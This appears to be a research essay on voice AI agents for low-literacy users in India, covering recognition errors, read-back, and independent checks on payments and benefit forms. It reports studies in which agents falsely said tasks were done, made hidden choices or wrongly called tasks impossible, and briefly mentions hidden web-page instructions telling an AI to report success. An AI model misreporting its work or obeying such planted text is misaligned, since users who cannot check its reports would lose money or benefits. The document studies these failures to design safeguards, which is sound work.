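Now assume, for illustration, that the agent reads the answers back and that this corrects 80% of the errors. The error rate per field falls from 7.5% to 1.5%, and the chance of a fully correct form rises to 0.985 to the eighth power, or about 89%.

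The simple calculation also assumes that errors are independent. The share of forms that are fully correct could be as high as 92.5% if all the errors fell in the same few calls, such as those with a very bad line, or as low as 40% if no call had more than one error. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how errors build up when voice agents collect details from simulated English-speaking callers. With three fields to fill, the agents got everything right in 53% of calls, compared with the 46% expected if errors were independent. The simple calculation may therefore be a little pessimistic, but it is a reasonable guide.

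### Read-back takes time

FormBharo's agent is designed not to read answers back to the caller. A reply fails one of the five tests if it repeats the caller's answer. The agent may acknowledge an answer with "samajh gaya" (understood), which a caller could hear just after the agent has recorded the wrong clinic. Once the form is complete, the agent ends the call without a summary. Yet Dalmia and colleagues warn that wrong data could lead to delayed or denied care, and they ask for ways to confirm or correct it before wider use.

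These positions are compatible if the agent keeps each turn short and saves the read-back for later. Speed matters on the phone. Dalmia and colleagues wanted the extraction model to finish within five seconds and the reply model within four seconds in 95% of turns, so a caller may already wait several seconds between questions.

Ray and Barres first let agents decide when to verify an answer, then gave them a fixed procedure of asking, spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming. The procedure raised the share of successful calls by 15 to 37 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to calls that mostly collected one detail. If each of eight details added that much time, the call would last about three minutes longer.

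Reading all eight answers back at the end might take half a minute, but Rekha would have to check eight facts in a row. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) times confirmations by weighing the agent's accuracy against the time needed to find mistakes and redo the work. On that reasoning, the agent should confirm at once that Rekha is pregnant, because later questions depend on it. It can read back the other answers two or three at a time.

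Catching an error doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it. Ray and Barres programmed their simulated callers to correct every faulty read-back, but when the agents chose their own approach, they corrected only 24% to 37% of the errors they checked. They often repeated the error or invented another value. Agents recovered more often when they used both spelling and read-back (35%) than when they used read-back alone (26%), but Rekha can't spell her name aloud.

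She needs ways to give information without spelling it. The agent can offer clinics from a list for her district and get her phone number from the call. She could enter amounts and ID digits on the keypad, since the field research described earlier found that many people with low literacy dial phone numbers by entering each digit. The evidence on keypads is mixed. Dalmia and colleagues cite one study in which users preferred keypads to poor speech recognition, and another in which people with low literacy completed more tasks with a well-designed speech system than with a keypad. If the agent gets the same answer wrong twice, it should transfer her to a person.

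### "Dhai sau" heard as "dedh sau"

Suppose Rekha asks to pay Ramesh "dhai sau", 250 rupees, and the recogniser writes "dedh sau", 150. Both amounts are plausible for groceries and below her spending cap, so the amount would not lead the code or the bank to reject the payment. As with "do sau", repeating the short form might not expose the mistake.

The agent could instead say, "Ek sau pachaas rupaye. Ek sau ka note, aur ek pachaas ka note." (One hundred and fifty rupees. One 100-rupee note and one 50-rupee note.) Rekha is thinking of two 100-rupee notes and one 50-rupee note, so she can notice that a 100-rupee note is missing. When she corrects the amount, the agent has to describe the new amount in the same way and ask again before it pays.

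The synthetic voice must also say the amount correctly. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports that voice systems mispronounced codes, digits and names far more often than they made other speech errors. One said "LEX" for the airport code LAX, and another dropped the K from flight SK915 three times in a row. Ray and Barres found clear defects in 2% to 4% of the agents' utterances. A garbled read-back might lead Rekha to "correct" an amount that was already right. For payments, the developer can avoid most of this risk by playing recorded numbers instead of synthesizing them.

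### Languages and dialects

Rekha is fortunate to speak Hindi. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, tested 14 recognisers on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation in 15 languages, from more than 36,000 speakers. Their measure of word errors accepts alternative spellings. Three of the stronger systems did much worse on some languages of north and central India than on Hindi:

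| Language | Scribe v2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Sarvam Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Marathi | 12.9% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 20.3% | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| Bhojpuri | 23.5% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| Maithili | Not tested | 25.6% | 24.8% |

Scribe v2, the recogniser that Dalmia and colleagues chose, makes about three times as many errors in Bhojpuri as in Hindi. Average error rates were mostly below 10% in Uttar Pradesh, where Rekha lives, but higher in north Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. Error rates can be highest for migrants, such as Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, for whom they were 55% to 65%.

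Short answers are also harder to recognise because they give the system less context. Amazon's recogniser got 10.5% of words wrong in utterances longer than five seconds and 18.7% in those shorter than two seconds. FormBharo's test recordings use full sentences, such as "The name of my Anganwadi [public clinic] is Ghorakshpalli". A caller may say only the name, so the agent could ask her to answer in a full sentence.

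The speakers in *Voice of India* joined through an online platform, so probably few of them were unable to read. The researchers found that error rates differed only slightly by income and were slightly lower for women than for men.

Tests in other languages show similar gaps. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that 11 dictation systems all got roughly half or more of the words wrong in Emirati Arabic. In English, two recognisers wrote 82% and 88% of name words correctly, about 6.5 percentage points lower than for other words. For 13 of 16 whispered English clips, at least one system had an error rate above 30%. Such errors could affect Rekha if she lowers her voice so that her family won't hear about her pregnancy.

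Some errors are obvious enough for ordinary code to catch. *WaxalNet* (2026), a study of 19 African languages, found that small recognition models sometimes got stuck repeating the same text. When transcribing one Soga recording, a model wrote "emiti" more than 100 times. A program can detect such a loop and ask the caller to repeat her answer, but it cannot detect a wrong name that is plausible.

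A caller's accent can prevent them from reaching the service at all. *τ-Voice* (2026) links accents to failures in confirming who is calling, and describes agents that stopped responding after repeated failures. In Ray and Barres's tests, each agent's success rate was 15 to 28 points lower with its worst caller voice than with its best, but no agent checked more carefully with its worst one. A developer therefore can't rely on the agent to decide which callers need a read-back.

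### When "hmm" counts as an answer

People murmur while they listen. In Hindi, they may say "hmm", "ji" or "haan" just to show that they are following, although "haan" also means "yes". Many voice agents treat any speech followed by silence as a complete answer.

*Everything Counts* describes how Emma asked a voice agent to read her the newspaper in French. Five times she said something like "oui" or "d'accord" to encourage it, and each time it stopped partway through its next sentence. Once it got as far as "do you want me to", stopped, said "perfect" and began a summary, so Emma had to explain that she wanted the article itself. She eventually stopped saying these words of encouragement.

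Emma lost only time, but a similar mistake during a consent call could be serious. If Rekha murmurs "hmm" while the agent explains where her health details will go, the agent might cut the explanation short or record a yes. FormBharo's speech detector can respond to a sound lasting a tenth of a second, and its scripted tests don't show how it would handle a murmur.

A developer can reduce this risk by writing code that ignores such sounds during an explanation and accepts an answer only after the question has ended. Before submitting a form or paying, the agent could require a phrase such as "haan, bhej do" (yes, send it) or a key press, and ask again if the user says "hmm".

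### What else the voice changes

A speaker's voice can also affect how a model treats them, even when the model recognizes every word correctly. In the study of stereotyped occupation choices described earlier, Holtermann and colleagues also had models write short profiles of a man and a woman who had said the same thing. Gemini Pro used "authoritative" and "analytical" more often for the men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" more often for the women. Models better at telling men's voices from women's tended to show stronger stereotypes, and changing a voice's pitch changed the strength of the effect.

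FormBharo avoids this route because its language models receive text instead of sound. The text can still reveal the speaker's gender, since Hindi verbs often show it. Dalmia and colleagues also cite research by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara in which language models gave worse answers to people with less English or lower literacy. To test whether either effect changes how an agent fills in a form, a developer can give it the same request in different voices and wordings.

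People may want to know that a system can infer personal traits from their voice before they agree to speak. In a US survey of 1,000 people by Holtermann and colleagues, 43% of those who had never used a chatbot said they were strongly concerned about such inferences, compared with 8% of daily users. New users like Rekha may therefore care more about this than the people who build and test agents.

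### How often people catch a wrong read-back

The calculation for the eight-field form assumed that read-back would fix 80% of errors. No study described here has measured this rate for people with low literacy, and the nearest results are discouraging. In *Identifying Speech Input Errors Through Audio Only Interaction* (2018), listeners missed more than half of the recognition errors when a synthetic voice read their words back. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (2020), Hong, Vaing and colleagues found that 12 blind participants caught only 40% of the errors, which was not significantly different from the result for 12 sighted participants. The researchers had expected blind people to do better because they use synthetic speech so much.

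Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, asked 48 native English speakers to record sentences and listen to the recogniser's transcripts read aloud. Participants correctly judged whether a transcript contained an error 76% to 85% of the time, depending on how the system read it. They did best when the voice slowed down only for results the recogniser was unsure about, which an agent could easily copy. They located only 49% of the individual errors, and only 2% of the words the recogniser had added, though most of them found the task easy.

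Rekha might do better than the participants in that study because she would be checking her own name and a familiar amount, not a sentence from Twitter, and would have a stronger reason to care. But she might also do worse, because she would have only her memory to check against, while they could compare the audio with the written sentence. She may also hesitate to contradict the agent.

If read-back fixed 40% of FormBharo's errors instead of 80%, only 69% of eight-field forms would be fully correct, or 74% if it fixed half. The wrong-amount test proposed earlier would provide the missing rate for payments, and researchers could extend it to enrolments by having the agent read back some wrong names, clinics and months on practice forms. They would count how many errors callers caught, how many correct answers callers rejected, and how many corrections the agent then recorded properly. If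 callers caught about 80% of errors, estimating that rate to within five points would take roughly 250 wrong read-backs, and more if each caller heard several.

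## How a user can check what the agent did

Suppose Rekha has understood both requests and said yes, and the agent has heard her correctly. When it then says "Done," she still doesn't know whether Ramesh has his money or the benefit office has her form. Blind people already have this problem with agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and studies show how often these agents say a task is done when it isn't.

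### False completions

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week. They used it for shopping, travel, calendars, documents and email. The participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out. It failed to finish 92 of them and reported the other 484 as completed. Two annotators then compared those reports with the screenshots and logs:

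| What had happened | Tasks | Share of the 484 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 | 39% |
| The agent made a clear mistake | 113 | 23% |
| The request left out something important, and the agent left it blank, kept a default or guessed | 107 | 22% |
| Several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one without asking | 75 | 15% |

The annotators judged 295 of the 484 reports (61%) to be false completions, but that count includes debatable cases. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several flavours that shared the lowest price. Some people would call that task done. Clear mistakes alone account for 23% of the reports, which is still far too many for a user who has only the report to rely on.

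The 75 hidden choices matter for consent even where the result was acceptable. Peng and colleagues report that in 95% of the cases where the agent had not asked, participants never realised they had a choice. The interviews seem to have covered only 12 such tasks, so the figure can't be precise. A hidden choice could cost Rekha money, not just a preferred flavour. If a national and a state scheme both paid maternity money, the agent might enrol her in the smaller one and truthfully report that it had enrolled her.

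The participants still wanted the agent. With it, they had completed 40% of the tasks they discussed in the interviews, at 42 seconds per task, compared with 25% at 217 seconds per task with a screen reader alone.

### An agent that stops to ask

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. At each step it works as follows:

1. It plans its next actions and first carries out those that could reveal a choice, such as sorting the products by price.
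2. It asks itself questions about the request, the page and what it has done so far. Do several products fit? Is a date missing?
3. If any answer is yes, it checks whether it has enough detail for the user to decide, and collects more if it doesn't.
4. It then pauses, describes the options and waits. If it finds no choice to make, it carries on.

The order matters. If Morae asked about the sparkling water before sorting by price, it couldn't yet tell the user which flavours were tied.

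The researchers tested it on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, and ran each task three times. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial agent for websites:

| Success rate | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that needed a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Tasks that needed no pause | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| All tasks | 55.2% | 53.1% |

On the tasks that needed a pause, success meant stopping at the right step rather than finishing the task. Morae was therefore better at asking but worse at working alone. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early, and it missed 30% of the pauses it should have made. On the phone, Rekha would have to answer an extra question for each unnecessary pause.

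Ten blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents. On average they completed 5.5 with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the agent from the field study. Morae was the slowest, at 129 seconds compared with 87 and 56. Participants rated their awareness of the results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae, which plays sounds as it works and confirms each outcome. But they failed more than a third of the tasks with it, and the researchers did not measure how many of those failures the participants noticed.

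### Three weeks on people's own computers

The agent in the field study ran on GPT-4. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5, with eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, did part of the work for another 34% and failed on the rest. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed 38% to 48.5% of them.

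Several of the agent's mistakes would be hard to notice by ear. When saving a file, it selected PDF as the format but never pressed the final Save button. When asked to change a font and its size, it sometimes changed only the font. In Excel, it once kept creating new sheets because it didn't recognise that it had finished. Similar mistakes in Rekha's case would be filling in an enrolment form without sending it, leaving out an answer on a form, and paying Ramesh a second time.

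The agent also wrongly reported that a task was impossible, the opposite of a false completion. When a user asked for custom margins in Word, it couldn't find the setting and said no such option existed. If it likewise told Rekha that no benefit was available to her, she might never apply. No receipt or alert would correct the mistake, because there would be no application to trigger one.

Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped giving it the kinds of work it had failed at. The 52.5% figure therefore covers only the tasks participants were willing to hand over. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

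AI companies have since released stronger models, which would probably complete more of these commands. An agent that pays through a bank's own software also has an advantage over one that clicks through screens, because the bank's system reports whether the payment succeeded. But even if an agent got 99% of payments right, someone who made two payments a week would have about one wrong payment a year and little reason to be looking for it.

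### How blind people check what AI tells them

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in the United States about apps that describe whatever the phone's camera sees. Like users who can't read an agent's outputs, users of these apps have to judge an answer they can't compare with the original, although the apps don't act for them. To judge the answers, participants tried the app on familiar things where a mistake would do no harm, relied on their other senses and skills, asked a sighted person, or compared the answer with one from another app or device.

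Users disagreed about whether the app should show a confidence level. Some thought this would let them discard bad answers quickly, while others didn't want the extra information to interrupt their work. They also wanted to be able to challenge a wrong answer directly.

These strategies take effort, and a check can have the same barrier as what it is meant to check. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on blind people who design 3D objects, cites earlier work in which disabled researchers found that the means of verification was often inaccessible too. Rekha's written receipt is an example. She needs an independent channel she can listen to, and Indian shops already have one.

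### A speaker that announces payments

A soundbox is a small speaker on a shop counter that announces each payment the shop receives. It can speak 11 regional languages and repeat the last announcement at the press of a button, according to PwC's *The soundbox sentinel* (2024). WARC's *Sound boxes solve a digital payment pain point* reports that Paytm alone had 6.8 million in use by the third quarter of its 2023 financial year.

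The experience of merchants who relied on their phones shows why an announcement helps. Jain, Varanasi and Dell (2021), in *Who is protecting us?*, studied 24 low-income merchants in Delhi, Mumbai and Hyderabad. Most relied only on a text message to confirm a payment, and half said customers had cheated them with a fake confirmation, such as a screenshot of the previous day's payment. When one merchant didn't receive the message, the customer blamed the phone network and showed him a screen reporting a successful transfer, so he let the customer go. That night his son explained that the screen showed an old payment. The merchant had trusted evidence that the customer controlled, as Rekha does when she trusts the agent's "Done."

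If Rekha is standing in the shop, she and Ramesh both hear the soundbox announce the amount. They would notice if the payment was too large or didn't arrive, for example because it went to another Ramesh. The soundbox wouldn't announce a second payment to someone else, and it doesn't help if she is at home.

A soundbox may also stay silent after a payment has gone through. Just over half of the 51 merchants in PwC's survey had operational problems, including weak batteries and announcements skipped at busy times. If Rekha hears nothing and tells the agent to try again, she may pay twice, so she should check her balance first.

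Fraudsters can imitate soundboxes. About 91% of the merchants in the same survey reported problems such as dummy soundboxes, false payment codes stuck over real ones, and late announcements. The figure combines fraud with delays, so it doesn't show how many merchants lost money. PwC's survey contradicts its claim that soundboxes have made the false codes obsolete.

It is less clear whether a fake payment app can make a real soundbox announce a payment. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake UPI apps conning establishment owners* cites cybercrime researchers who say it can, although the police had registered no cases. PhonePe, which supplies such speakers, tells merchants fake apps cannot trigger them. Both accounts could be partly right if a fraudster's phone plays a copy of the announcement and a busy merchant assumes it came from his own speaker. Ramesh could check by pressing his speaker's repeat button.

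Many street vendors can't afford a soundbox, according to ICTworks, which reports that Paytm's costs 375 rupees to set up and 125 rupees a month to rent. Payment companies may drop the rent once they can charge merchants for each transaction, according to Business Standard's *Payment firms may drop soundbox rent as UPI merchant charges take shape* (2026). Yadav (2026), in *NPCI Unveils UPI Merchant Scheme, QR Codes and Soundboxes Draw Incentives*, reports that NPCI also plans incentives for soundboxes at small merchants.

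Business Today's *Can the soundbox become a bank branch?* (2026) describes companies that want to turn soundboxes into voice assistants for banking. That could make soundboxes less useful as a check. If one company ran both Rekha's agent and the soundbox that confirmed the agent's payments, the confirmation would no longer be independent.

### A call from the bank or the clinic

After a payment, the bank could phone Rekha at home and read her the amount and the recipient from its own records. The call would expose a wrong amount, a second payment or, if the bank named the shop as well as the man, a payment to the wrong Ramesh. She would still have to notice the mistake, and the read-back tests described earlier suggest that many people would not.

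The bank won't call about a payment that never happened, so the agent has to tell her beforehand when to expect the call. If it doesn't come, she'll know something is wrong. Knowing when to expect a call matters even more for the enrolment. The benefit office or her clinic could promise to call within two days of receiving a form. If nobody calls, she can ask whether the form arrived. When the office calls, it should ask which clinic she attends and how many months pregnant she is, and compare her answers with the form.

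A fraudster can easily imitate a call from the bank, making a false number appear on Rekha's phone and asking for her PIN. The trick is more convincing because some genuine services also call customers back and ask for their PIN, including the spoken payment service described earlier and one in NPCI's *Product Booklet*. Someone who pays this way every week learns that such calls are normal. A call that only checks a past payment should never ask for a PIN. Rekha should also be able to hang up and ring the bank herself, on a number that someone she trusts has saved under a picture of the bank.

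### Balances, messages and recordings

Rekha could also ask the bank for her balance before and after the payment. If it falls from 6,000 rupees to 5,750, then 250 rupees have left her account. She could see from this whether the payment was too large, was made twice or wasn't made at all, and whether there was a hidden fee, but not who got the money.

People can also misunderstand a correct balance. Eighteen of the 24 merchants were unsure how their earnings moved from the payment app to the bank. One panicked when his app showed zero rupees, until a neighbour explained that the app had transferred the money. The bank could tell Rekha "250 rupees less than this morning" and mention any other money that had come in or gone out. The balance must come from the bank, because an agent that made a mistake could repeat it when reading out the balance. A fraudster could set up a false balance line,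 so here too she should call the saved number.

Rekha could choose someone she trusts, such as her sister, to receive and read a message about each payment. Relatives uncovered some of the frauds that Jain and colleagues describe. One merchant's nephew sent a small test payment and saw a stranger's name appear, because someone had stuck another payment code over the shop's own. Rekha's sister could notice a strange name too, but she might not notice a payment of 350 rupees instead of 250, because she doesn't know what Rekha bought. She would also learn about every payment Rekha makes. A fraudster could send the sister a fake message or replace her number with his own, so the bank should call Rekha before it changes the number.

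A stored recording can settle an argument about what Rekha asked for, but it doesn't reveal a mistake. It would show that she said 250, but not what the agent then sent to the bank. In Jain and colleagues' study, four merchants said that the sales staff who set up their payment apps had entered their own bank details and taken the merchants' earnings. Two other merchants openly recorded the staff on a spouse's or friend's phone, and felt that this discouraged cheating. Today a fraudster could clone Rekha's voice to fake a yes, and the company behind the agent could lose or alter the file. Giving the bank a copy as soon as the call ends would make both harder to get away with.

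### A second model that reads the record

After GPT-4o does a task in Morae, the user can have Gemini 2.0 Flash, a different company's model, check from the screen whether the task is complete. In their technical evaluation, Peng and colleagues tested when Morae pauses but did not test this completion check.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) provides better evidence that comparing models can help. Its system had three models describe a picture three times each, then pointed out where the nine descriptions differed. The 15 blind participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description, and 14 of them preferred to see the variations. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable. Lower trust is useful if it makes people look more closely, but Rekha could distrust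 a correct payment because two models worded their reports differently. For her, the system should mention only differences in facts such as the amount, the recipient or the clinic.

This approach misses any mistake that all the models make. If the second model reads the agent's summary, it only repeats the agent's claim. Like the software suggested earlier, it should check the benefit office's own records to see whether the form arrived. To catch a wrong clinic, it also needs the audio of Rekha's answer, because a transcript could contain the same mistake as the form.

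A fraudster could show both models the same fake receipt, or hide instructions in a web page for any AI reading it to report success. Fetching the record from an address that the benefit office has published would prevent the simpler versions of these tricks.

### Rekha's payment and enrolment

No single check would catch everything that could go wrong on Rekha's call:

| What went wrong | What could expose it | What would miss it |
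|---|---|---|
| The payment never left her account | Ramesh's silent soundbox, an unchanged balance | A bank call that only follows completed payments |
| Ramesh got 350 rupees instead of 250 | The soundbox, the bank's call, the balance | Her sister, who doesn't know the price |
| Another Ramesh got the 250 | The silent soundbox, a bank call that names the shop | The balance |
| The agent paid Ramesh twice | A second announcement, the balance | A recording of her request |
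| The agent never sent the form | A second model that looks in the office's records, or a promised call that doesn't come | The recording, the balance |
| The form names the wrong clinic | A call in which the office asks for the clinic | A second model that reads only the form |
| The agent wrongly said there was no benefit | A health worker, the office's own phone line | Every payment alert |

The user can check the payment easily. In the shop, she listens for the soundbox, and at home, she waits for the bank's call. She needs to ask for her balance only if the soundbox stays silent, the call doesn't come, or either one sounds wrong.

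For the enrolment, the call from the benefit office should be the main check, because the office holds the form that determines whether she gets the money. A second model could look for the form on the same day, so that she doesn't lose two days if the submission fails. The agent should also give her the office's number when it tells her she can't get a benefit.

Once Rekha finds a mistake, she needs someone who can correct it. *To Pay or Not to Pay?* (2026), a study of how people use UPI apps, says that fraud victims have to contact the police and their banks to seek a refund. GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' trade body, subtitled its survey of Indian consumers "More Reporting, Less Trust in Outcomes". Rekha would also find it hard to complete a written complaint. The bank's checking call could let her say "that's wrong" and then connect her to a person who opens the complaint for her.

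### How far blind users' results apply

The rates of false completion measure the agents more than their users. They would apply to Rekha if she used the same agents for the same tasks, but formatting a document is quite different from paying a shopkeeper. Her results could also be worse, because Kodandaram and colleagues ran their study entirely in English, and the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed said their apps handled other languages poorly.

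The ways of checking what the agent did work less well for Rekha. Participants in the Morae field study, who worked in fields such as accounting and software engineering, could review a written list of the agent's steps, but even they found that the list seldom showed reliably whether a task had succeeded. Rekha has no list on a phone call, and she may not know what a finished application should contain.

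But she can see, so the bank could send her a photo of the shop it paid, with a drawing of the banknotes. She would notice at once if the shop belonged to a stranger.

Rekha could adapt some of the strategies that blind people use. Just as they test an app on something familiar, she could test the agent with a ten-rupee payment while standing in Ramesh's shop. She could also ask someone who can read for help, though she would give up some privacy, as blind people do when they ask a sighted person. Comparing two apps would be harder for her because she would need a second service that worked by voice in her language.

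### A trial with planted errors

None of these studies measured how many false completions people with low literacy would notice. The method used in the study of UPI users could be adapted to measure this. In that study, 46 people in India used a simulated payment app and received a mixture of honest and fraudulent requests. They made the right decision 82.6% of the time when the app displayed warnings, compared with 65.4% without them. Allowing an honest payment counted as right, so nobody could score well by refusing everything. But these participants already used UPI, and they were deciding whether to make a payment rather than checking one afterwards.

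A trial for Rekha's situation would recruit people who cannot read and give each a practice account with a small amount of real money. Over a month, each person would ask an agent to make 20 payments or practice applications. The researchers would secretly make two of each person's requests go wrong, for example by sending 350 rupees instead of 250 or not sending a form, while the agent still said "Done." Participants would agree beforehand to some deliberate mistakes without knowing when they would happen, and would get back any money they lost.

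The researchers would randomly assign people to hear the agent's report alone or with one other check: a bank or office call, a message to a chosen person, or a second model's report. To detect a difference of 20 percentage points, they would again need about 100 people in each group. They would also count the correct payments that people disputed, and make one fake bank call to each person to see how many started to enter a PIN. Real mistakes should be rarer than one in ten, so people in the trial would probably be more alert than ordinary users, which would make the detection rates somewhat too high.

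The trial should continue until each person has either got the mistake corrected or given up. Participants would complain through the service's ordinary phone line, and the researchers would record how long it took them to reach someone and to get the money back or the form corrected. If 60% of people notice a mistake and half of those get it corrected within a week, the service has repaired 30% of its mistakes in that time. Better alerts that helped 90% of people notice would increase this to 45%, while a better complaints line that corrected 90% of reported mistakes would increase it to 54%.
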